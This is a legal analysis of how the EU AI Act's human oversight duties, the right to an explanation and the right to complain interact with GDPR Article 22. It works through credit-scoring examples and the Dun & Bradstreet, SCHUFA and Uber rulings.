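Corrêa and colleagues call the appointed overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". An employee who clicked "confirm" can still be blamed even if the interface was poor and the workload too heavy. They argue that deployers, who are free to organise oversight, should also be responsible for defining and testing the overseer's tasks before assigning them. This is a reasonable reading of Article 26, though the article does not state it explicitly.

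A bank or other financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically meets the AI Act's duty to monitor the system's operation, which saves duplicate paperwork. However, much of that law exists to keep banks financially sound, and a model can be very good at avoiding losses while treating some applicants unfairly. This rule covers only monitoring, so the bank must still assign a competent overseer.

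### What the affected person hears about it

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system's use. A job applicant is not yet a worker, so she would normally have to rely on Article 26(11).

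Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that paragraph 11 reaches further than the GDPR's duty to inform people about automated decisions. A bank has to give notice even if an employee makes the final decision and the score only assists her. Under the GDPR alone, a controller that adds a human to the process can argue that it need not mention the automation.

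A single line on the application form stating that the bank uses an AI system to assess creditworthiness would probably satisfy paragraph 11. The bank need not say who oversees the system, how to reach that person or, as Levitina notes, what the system's use implies for the applicant. Paragraph 11 also does not specify when the notice must be given, whereas workers must receive theirs in advance. Both duties apply only to high-risk systems.

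Workers are in a somewhat better position. Paragraph 7 gives them information but no veto. However, their representatives can act on that information collectively, and Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or adopt laws that give workers stronger protection.

Article 27 comes closest to connecting oversight with complaints. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the duty covers:

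- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for most Annex III systems
- any deployer of a system for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance

The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe the human oversight measures and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its "complaint mechanisms". A private company that uses AI to filter job applications generally does not have to carry out this assessment, even though hiring is on the Annex III list.

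A bank must write the assessment, but Article 27 sets no minimum standard for the complaint mechanism, so the bank could describe its ordinary customer service department. The article sets no deadline for answering a complaint and gives the applicant no right to a new decision. It also does not require the complaint to reach the overseer, who could use it to spot a fault in the model. The bank sends the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to show them to applicants or to consult applicants beforehand.

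The duty applies to the first use of a system, and in similar cases the bank may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. It must update the information if it considers that something has changed. Since this summer's amendments, it can also complete parts of the assessment by referring to the data protection impact assessment it already did under the GDPR. That seems sensible where the two overlap, but it also makes it easier to complete the document without thinking again about complaints.

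### Good overseers and enough time

The Act requires overseers to be competent but does not define competence. Levitina objects that it sets no quality standards for them and does not require deployers to evaluate their performance, so the requirements "risk existing only on paper". She proposes that deployers write detailed job descriptions, assess overseers periodically and keep records that allow an auditor to trace each intervention. The impact assessment under Article 27 could cover these measures. Her standards would also include personal qualities such as impartiality and benevolence, which would be much harder for an authority to check than a training certificate.

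Evaluating overseers is hard, at least in lending. A bank sees the loss when an employee overrides a low score to approve a borrower who then defaults, but if she lets a mistaken refusal stand, it never learns that the applicant would have repaid. An overseer judged on visible mistakes therefore has a good reason to leave refusals alone. A fair evaluation would need another measure, such as a second, blind review of a sample of refused applications.

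The rules on training have since weakened. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and deployers need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. In the recitals, the European Union justifies the change mainly by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so a bank must still train the overseer of a high-risk system. The change matters more for her colleagues, such as the manager who decides how many files she handles.

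That number may matter more than her training. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not requiring that overseers have enough time. An employee who has to clear 300 applications in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, which is hardly enough to read a bank statement. The "necessary support" in Article 26 arguably includes time, but a bank under cost pressure probably won't adopt that reading unprompted.

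Corrêa and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight could make decisions fairer: reducing bias, ensuring that someone is accountable, and bringing in empathy for a person's circumstances. In their view, the Act supports each only partly. Reducing bias and bringing in empathy also require different work, and a bank that pays for only one of them can still say that it has human oversight. An overseer needs to compare thousands of decisions to find bias against a district, but needs to read one file properly to understand that an applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital.

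### Testing whether oversight works

The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance with Article 14 before selling the system, and no outside body has to test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways such testing could develop.

One is a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors know how to use them. But a company could tick every box while its overseers approve whatever the system suggests. This is a serious problem if "effective" oversight means involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, as it does in the EDPS presentation.

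The other is to measure that impact by having overseers monitor a system for a set period and counting how often they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A bank could plant false debts in 50 of 1,000 files and count how many its employee finds. Langer and colleagues expect such studies to be expensive and to need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not carry over from one bank to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff.

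It is also harder to tell whether an employee caught an unfair score than whether they caught a planted false debt, because unfairness depends on which definition of fairness one uses, and the common definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, particularly if a company justifies it afterwards. Small businesses may instead avoid useful systems because they cannot tell what the law requires. Starting with a checklist and running experiments where its results are unclear would partly solve these problems, and this approach seems suitable for credit scoring.

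### The state of the standards

Under the AI Act, technical standards are supposed to turn general requirements into specific ones. Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then show that their system meets those requirements.

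The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The committee responsible originally combined human oversight with logging and transparency, as shown by ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229*, a Serbian project based on the early version. It later separated the topics, and the first part of the new series, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

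The draft covers several of the critics' concerns. DIN lists sections on testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, on overload, and on periodic review of oversight assignments. The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, and provides for systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. For biometric identification, it includes mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other, which could help in the case of the two colleagues in the control room.

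However, DIN describes the document as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it will help the software company more than the bank. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not the bank's duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. That duty is the part of oversight that depends most on staffing, workload and authority, and it will therefore have the least technical guidance.

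Deployers can also use other guidance. In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) published a checklist for human oversight of automated decisions, which calls for more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high. It is written for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. An international guidance document, which DIN (2025) lists as *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, reached the draft stage in November 2025. None of these binds a private bank or gives it a presumption of conformity. Article 14 will apply to credit scoring from December 2027 whether or not the European standard is ready.

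## What do the AI Act's rights to an explanation and to complain add?

Two articles in the AI Act's chapter on enforcement give a refused loan applicant rights she can exercise herself, which human oversight does not. Article 86 lets her ask the bank to explain its decision, and Article 85 lets her complain to an authority if she suspects a breach of the Act. The GDPR already contained a right to information about automated decisions and a right to complain, so the value of the new articles depends largely on what the GDPR's rights don't cover.

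### Who can ask for an explanation

Under Article 86(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, an affected person can ask the deployer for an explanation if:

- the deployer made a decision about them on the basis of the output of a high-risk AI system
- the system is on the Annex III list, but not under its heading for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly
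- they consider that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights

Article 86 covers only AI systems listed in Annex III. This leaves out AI in regulated products, so a patient whose doctor relied on an AI-based medical device generally cannot use Article 86. The article also excludes critical infrastructure, but this probably matters less because systems that manage road traffic or the electricity supply seldom produce decisions about individuals.

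Most importantly, the first condition does not require a decision to be fully automated. Article 86 covers any decision made "on the basis of" a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee weighs a system's credit score against the rest of the file and refuses the loan, the applicant can still ask for an explanation. But Article 86 does not say how much the score must have influenced the employee. A bank might argue that she barely looked at it, and the applicant would find that hard to disprove.

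The last condition depends on what the affected person thinks. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, reads it as a subjective test and concludes that Article 86 could cover almost every significant decision made with a high-risk system. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, treats the same condition as a limit that spares deployers from having to explain systems with little impact. The words "that they consider" support Nizioł's reading. An applicant who suspects that the model marked her down because of her age claims an effect on her right to non-discrimination, and the bank cannot refuse to explain merely because it disagrees.

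Nizioł also reads "any affected person" as including companies, which have no right of access under the GDPR. This may add little in practice, because most Annex III entries, including the one on creditworthiness, concern natural persons. A limited company refused a bank loan would therefore usually fail the second condition.

Article 86 is harder to apply when a credit agency runs the model and sells the bank only a score. The agency is then arguably the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority, but the bank makes the decision. Read strictly, Article 86 would apply to neither. Nizioł proposes extending the SCHUFA judgment to the AI Act. Under that judgment, an agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency would then have to give the applicant an explanation. This seems sensible, but SCHUFA interpreted the GDPR, and no court has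 yet applied it to the AI Act.

### What the deployer must explain

The deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

For the first, a bank could explain that the model gave the application 540 points, that the bank refuses anyone below 580 unless an employee decides otherwise, and that an employee read the file and confirmed the refusal. The applicant would learn that her score meant a refusal by default and that an employee could have changed that outcome.

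The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. Nizioł suggests borrowing from Polish administrative law, which requires an official decision to state its legal basis, its outcome, and the factual and legal reasons for it. She also points to Polish banking law, which already gives people a right to an explanation of the basis for a decision about their creditworthiness. On this approach, "insufficient creditworthiness" would not be an adequate explanation, because it restates the outcome without giving the facts behind it. Recital 171 supports this approach, since under it the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

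Banks may find this difficult. Nizioł notes that a deployer using another company's system may not know the method behind it, and that with some models nobody can readily say which considerations produced a particular result. The Act partly addresses the first problem by requiring the provider's instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output. A bank that buys a model without this ability will have little to tell the applicant but would still have to answer, so it has good reason to ask about explanations before it buys.

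### When Article 86 gives way

Paragraph 2 removes the right where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes exceptions or restrictions. A national law might, for instance, exempt a system that selects tax returns for investigation, because people could use an explanation to learn how to avoid selection.

Article 23 of the GDPR allows similar restrictions but requires the restricting law to contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as its scope, the safeguards against abuse, and people's right to know about the restriction. Article 86(2) of the AI Act has no such requirement, so a legislature could restrict the right to an explanation with a shorter and vaguer law, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still limit what it could do.

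Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The phrase suggests that the GDPR can require part of an explanation and Article 86 the rest. The paragraph does not name the GDPR, so any EU law that gives people an equivalent right takes priority. If legislators narrowed the GDPR's right, Article 86 would automatically apply more broadly.

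The applicant cannot tell which law entitles her to an explanation until she knows whether an employee took a meaningful part in the refusal, which is one of the things she wants the bank to explain. Her best course is to cite both laws in the same letter and let the bank work out which one applies.

### The right of access and the Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that organisations must give without a request, often before they have decided anything. Radtke's *Right to explanation* reports that some lawyers therefore argued that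 an abstract description of the system was enough under Article 15 too.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that, according to the Vienna court that later heard her case, showed a very good credit standing, so the explanation she received contradicted the refusal.

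CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information. The agency challenged the order, claiming a trade secret protected any further information. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h), and the court's decision became final. The agency still sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to act because it thought the agency had already done enough.

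CK challenged this refusal in court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

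The CJEU held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it reached about them, mainly because people cannot properly express a view on a decision or contest it, as Article 22(3) allows, unless they understand the reasons for it. The controller must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that she can tell which of her data the mechanism used and how. The controller must do this even when the mechanism is complex.

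The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept information on how far different data would have changed the result, which lawyers and computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have scored 585 instead of 540 if she had not missed two payments last year.

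Such an explanation can help an applicant decide what to do. If the missed payments made the difference, she can tell the bank that she was in hospital at the time, and if it was her address, she may have grounds to allege discrimination. But the controller chooses which variation to report. A bank could truthfully say that another €400 of monthly income would have been enough, without mentioning that a different postcode would also have been enough. The duty to explain the procedure actually applied should prevent this, but the applicant would have to suspect the omission before she could complain.

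The general right of access also addresses the contradiction in CK's case by entitling her to the credit profile that the agency actually produced about her. If that profile differs from the result it sent her, the agency must explain how it obtained the actual profile.

CK won her case at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) but still did not have her explanation, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The dispute was over a contract for €10 a month, and the ruling came more than five years after the decision that CK had been trying to enforce.

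### Trade secrets

Companies that sell credit scores have good reason to keep their methods secret. A competitor could copy a published model, and applicants could learn to manipulate it. The expert's list of other people's scores would also have exposed those people's personal data.

The CJEU held that a controller that considers information protected must hand it to the competent data protection authority or court. Before anything is disclosed to the person, that body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

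This removes the easiest way to refuse an explanation, but it moves the dispute to an authority or a court. An applicant whose bank claims a trade secret will probably have to complain or sue before anyone examines that claim, and many people will not do that over a small loan.

Article 86 has no rule on trade secrets. A member state could try to create an exception under paragraph 2, and a court would then have to decide whether the CJEU's objection to the Austrian law also applies to the AI Act. It probably should, since both rights serve the same purpose and a blanket exclusion would defeat either.

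### How much does Article 86 still add?

The stronger the GDPR's right becomes, the less paragraph 3 leaves to Article 86.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person the data concern | An affected person, including a company on Nizioł's reading |
| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
| Decisions covered | Those under Article 22, so solely automated ones with significant effects | Significant decisions based on the output of an Annex III system other than critical infrastructure, even if a human takes part |
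| Harm required | None beyond the significant effects | An adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights, as the person sees it |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Time limit | One month, extendable by two | None stated |
| Relation to other EU law | Applies in its own right | Applies only where EU law does not already give the right |

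AlgoSoc doubted the value of Article 86 even before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because SCHUFA had widened the notion of an automated decision and an advocate general advising the CJEU had already read a right to an explanation into Article 15. But it thought Article 86 could still fill two gaps by covering decisions in which a human takes part and decisions made without personal data, such as those based on anonymised location data. Its example of the first was a public body whose algorithm selects people for a fraud investigation that officials then carry out.

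Radtke, writing after the judgment, thinks Article 86 adds less. He considers the two rights largely the same in scope, and the GDPR's explanation now covers most of what Article 86 would require. In his view, the AI Act mainly adds the explanation of the system's role. That could matter where several systems interact, because an affected person might need to know which one failed before claiming compensation under product liability law.

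Nizioł considers Article 86 the broader right and complementary to the GDPR. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, also concludes that Article 86 offers complementary protection, despite its apparent similarity to the GDPR's Article 22.

Radtke has the better argument on personal data. He points out that a decision about a specific person can in principle be traced back to that person, so it involves processing personal data. For example, a bank cannot refuse someone a loan without using any information about her. Anonymous data may shape a general policy, such as closing branches in a district, but such a policy usually involves no individual decision for Article 86 to cover.

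On human involvement, AlgoSoc and Nizioł seem right. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns automated decisions "within the meaning of Article 22(1)", and Radtke's point about personal data does not show that a decision was solely automated. Article 15(1)(h) does require information "at least" in Article 22 cases, which might allow a court to extend it to other decisions, but the CJEU has not done so. The difference shows in three versions of the same refusal:

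- **The software refuses the loan by itself.** The GDPR gives the applicant an explanation of the logic and the result. Article 86 adds little.
- **The bank draws strongly on an agency's score.** The agency must explain the score under the GDPR. Article 86 could add an account from the bank of how it used the score.
- **An employee seriously weighs the score and refuses.** The applicant can still obtain her data under the GDPR, including the score, but has no clear right to the logic behind it. Article 86 gives her an explanation of the score's role and of the refusal.

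The third version may become common once banks have to appoint overseers. Article 86 will then add the most, but it still doesn't give her a right to have the refusal reviewed.

Its reach also depends on how the provider classifies the system. A hiring tool that only prepares material for a recruiter may be exempt from the high-risk class, and AlgoSoc warns that companies could overuse this exemption to avoid their duties. A rejected candidate who asks for an explanation would then be told that Article 86 does not apply. The Digital Omnibus made that answer harder to check. Providers must still register exempted systems in an EU database, but they no longer have to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The candidate can still look up which exemption the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

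AlgoSoc notes that an affected person could instead ask a national court to order disclosure of the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions. This might produce more detail than the deployer's explanation, but it requires a lawsuit, whereas a person can get an explanation under Article 86 by writing to the deployer, at least if the deployer cooperates.

If a bank ignores a request for an explanation under Article 86, the Act offers no special remedy. The fines in Article 99(4), of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, do not cover breaches of Article 86. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act by an operator, so the bank's risk depends partly on national law.

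### Complaining to a market surveillance authority

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain if they have grounds to consider that somebody has infringed the Act (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*). Steptoe adds that individuals and organisations can do so without showing a specific interest or legal standing. A journalist, a trade union or a competitor of the software company could therefore complain about a credit-scoring system that has never scored them.

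The AI Act's right to complain is wider than the GDPR's, under which people complain about the processing of their own data. It also covers the companies that provide AI systems. A loan applicant often has no GDPR right against the software company that built the model, but she can report that company to a market surveillance authority. If the model gives everyone from one district a lower score, the authority can require the company to correct it for all of them.

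The authority owes the complainant far less in return. It must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require it to investigate a particular complaint, reply by a certain date or give reasons for doing nothing. This follows the logic of product safety, in which a complaint is evidence about a product. Many complaints about the same scoring system may lead an authority to inspect it, but a single applicant may receive only an acknowledgement, or no reply at all.

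A data protection authority, by contrast, has to investigate her complaint to an appropriate extent and tell her the outcome, and she can take the authority to court if it fails to act. The AI Act gives her no equivalent right to sue a market surveillance authority that fails to act. National administrative law may provide one, but a court could find it hard to say that an authority broke a duty that only requires it to take complaints into account.

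The European Commission's *Recital 170* justifies the modest right on the ground that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems. This large assumption is more convincing for a solely automated refusal, which the GDPR covers, than for one in which an employee took part.

Complainants also have to find the right authority. For a bank's credit-scoring system, this will normally be the national financial supervisor. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can investigate after an Article 85 complaint, but it supervises deployers of these systems only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

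Suppose an AI company sells a recruitment tool built on its own language model. A rejected candidate would have to complain to the AI Office if she blames the tool, or to a national authority if she blames the employer's use of it, and she may not know which was at fault. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a provider. The AI Office must then tell that authority within four months whether it will act, but it does not have to tell the candidate.

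Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights may help the candidate more. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work, and that authority must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating a discrimination claim could therefore see test results that the candidate would not receive herself.

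### Acting together

A loan applicant can rarely show from one refusal that a model treats a whole group unfairly, and few people would sue over just one. The Representative Actions Directive, a 2020 EU law, allows designated bodies such as consumer organisations to sue traders on behalf of many consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws that such actions can enforce. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), this part of the Act has applied since 27 July 2026.

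A consumer organisation can ask a court to stop an infringement without proving that any particular consumer lost money. If a bank ran its scoring model with no competent overseer, the organisation could seek an order requiring the bank to appoint one. Compensation is harder to obtain because the directive provides only a procedure for claiming it. The right to the money must come from another law, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 82. The directive covers both the AI Act and the GDPR, so an organisation with evidence of both infringements could include them in one action.

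The directive protects consumers against traders, so it suits a refused borrower well, but not someone rejected by an employer or denied a benefit by a welfare office. Those people would need other forms of collective action under national law. The organisation also needs evidence about the system, and individual explanations could supply some of it. If 200 applicants pass on what their bank told them, the organisation may see a pattern that no applicant could have seen alone.

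### Do these rights apply yet?

Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in the original *Article 113*. Both are in Chapter IX, which none of the exceptions in Article 113 covers. Of the dates in Article 113, the Omnibus postponed only those for the rules on high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

People can use Article 85 now, but only to report breaches of rules that already apply. A worker whose employer uses AI to infer her emotions could complain, because the Act has prohibited most such systems in the workplace since February 2025. A loan applicant cannot yet complain that the bank has no competent person overseeing its AI, because the duty to assign one starts in December 2027. The European Union gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for the postponement, so some complainants may also have trouble finding an authority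 to complain to.

Article 86 probably does not cover any system yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems, and that the amended Article 111(2) uses the term "high-risk AI systems" for systems on the market before that date. But Article 111(2) also exempts the operators of those systems from the whole Act unless the design later changes significantly. To obtain an explanation under Article 86 today, the applicant would therefore also have to persuade a court that the exemption does not cover her right.

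Article 111(2) says that "this Regulation" applies to operators of older systems only after a significant change, and the Regulation includes Article 86, the right to an explanation. Read literally, this means a bank that keeps using a model first sold before December 2027 would owe no explanation under the AI Act, possibly for many years. A refused applicant could argue that the exemption should not cover explanations, because its recital discusses design changes and certification, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning its model.

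Lawyers advising companies have mostly treated the delay as a matter of compliance dates. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) describes the high-risk obligations as postponed but doesn't mention Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* rightly advises readers to check the date of each provision instead of assuming that all of them were postponed. The right in Article 86 has formally started to apply, but almost nobody can use it. A person refused a loan in December 2026 should instead ask for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR.

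## Does human oversight take away the right to contest?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If a bank has an employee take part in every credit refusal, its applicants may therefore lose that right. From December 2027 the AI Act will require the bank to assign someone to oversee its scoring system, and an obvious way to comply is to give that person a say in each refusal.

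Suppose two banks use the same model, and both still have a debt on file that the applicant has just paid off. At the first bank, the software rejects her application without human involvement. She can ask for a person to look at her case, point out that she has paid, and contest the decision. At the second bank, an employee reads the file, considers the model's score of 540 and rejects her application. Article 22 of the GDPR does not give her the right to have that decision reviewed.

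The second applicant had a human look at her file before the refusal, while the first has to request this afterwards. This gives the second applicant some protection, since an employee may notice that someone typed an income of €3,000 as €300. But the employee cannot tell from the file that the applicant has paid the debt, and Article 22 does not require the employee to ask.

### What "solely" means

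Under the Working Party's 2017 guidelines, a bank cannot escape Article 22 by having someone press a key, although the word "solely", read literally, would allow this. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the guidelines' main warnings that a controller cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

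The guidelines do not state how long a person must spend on a case or how often they must overrule the system. An employee who has no power to approve someone with a score of 540 clearly fails the test. It is harder to classify an employee who has that power but has used it only twice this year.

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the CJEU dealt with another way around Article 22, splitting a decision between two companies. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court saw that accepting this argument would leave applicants without protection. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

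The Court avoided this result by treating the score as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It dealt with "solely" in a single paragraph, finding that condition met because SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling. The lender's conduct mattered for a different condition, whether the score significantly affected the applicant. The German court had found that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and the Court accepted that finding, as a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out. If a lender approved a third of the applicants with low scores, a court might well treat the score as only a preparatory step.

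After SCHUFA, a credit agency cannot avoid Article 22 just because its customers employ loan officers. If those officers nearly always follow the score, the applicant can take her objections to the agency. The judgment does not cover cases where a bank calculates the score itself and one of its employees then acts on it.

### Two employees and an interview

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at human involvement eight months earlier, in a case four drivers brought against Uber. Uber had permanently closed their accounts for fraud. It said its software only raised the suspicion, after which members of a specialised risk team investigated under internal protocols. Two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the lower court had accepted this explanation and found the human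 intervention meaningful.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Uber had also not shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. In the translation quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

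On paper, two specialists who must agree are a stronger check than most banks are likely to have. Uber lost because it could not show what the specialists had done. It seems right to expect the company to show this, since a driver cannot know what happened in Uber's offices. The GDPR also requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with its principles.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened, so Article 22 did not apply. The court also found too little evidence that Uber had wrongly refused this driver's request for information, although it upheld the other three drivers' requests.

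The interview gave the fourth driver a valuable chance to answer the accusation before Uber decided. But if Uber misunderstood the answer, or the driver later found new evidence, the driver could not use Article 22 to reopen the case. The other three drivers had stronger rights after the decision, even though Uber treated them worse before it.

### What regulators look for

Data protection authorities have since tried to describe meaningful involvement in more detail. The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Spain's AEPD recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence (*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*).

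The Dutch consultation paper gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late. A reviewer who can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment will judge the case differently. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider such facts. A bank employee who sees only the score and the data behind it could therefore know too little for a refusal to fall outside Article 22.

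Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the system. In another Dutch example, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A bank could create the same pressure by setting a target for loan losses. A bank's procedures can also discourage disagreement. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) observes that if staff must justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it, a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them.

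The most practical suggestions come from EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Among other things, an organisation can:

- set a maximum workload for each shift
- keep overseers free of other tasks while they review
- record and analyse every override
- have more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects
- periodically test how staff decide without the system's help

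The last of these would help the bank assess the employee who overrode the score only twice this year. DLA Piper notes that very few overrides may mean that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. If she reaches mostly the same results with the score hidden, her agreement with it probably reflects her own judgement. If she approves many applicants with the score hidden whom she would refuse after seeing it, the bank has reason to worry that she relies on it too much.

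None of these documents binds a court, and the EDPS did not write its checklist as a test of legal compliance. The Dutch guidance is meant to help organisations make human intervention meaningful enough that Article 22(1) does not apply. A bank that follows it closely should make fewer mistakes, but as a side effect, the applicants it still wrongly refuses will have fewer rights than if the bank had followed the guidance badly.

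### Complying with the AI Act is not enough

An overseer who meets the AI Act's requirements may not automatically take a bank's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2021 opinion on the draft Act, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS wrote that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But the EDPS has since called it a myth that human supervision means decisions are not automated, as Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) reports.

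Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make the fullest legal argument against the bank's hope. On their reading of SCHUFA, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on an earlier automated one, even if the person responsible had both formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. A court applying this test has to look at the whole process of granting a loan, whereas Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover only the system's design and the staffing of its oversight. A bank can comply with both articles, and its overseer can be fully aware of automation bias, while the score still determines who gets a loan.

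Human oversight under the AI Act does not necessarily take away the GDPR right to contest a solely automated decision. An overseer can satisfy the AI Act by monitoring only approval rates, without anyone reading an applicant's file. If the applicant is then refused, the decision is solely automated under any interpretation of the GDPR.

Their interpretation of SCHUFA is less secure. The CJEU held that the agency's score was itself a decision, and that the way the agency produced it satisfied "solely". It did not hold that a decision becomes automated when an employee with real power relies heavily on a score. It expressly tied its concern about circumvention to cases with three parties. A bank that does its own scoring knows how the score was produced, and a court can simply examine whether the employee's involvement was meaningful.

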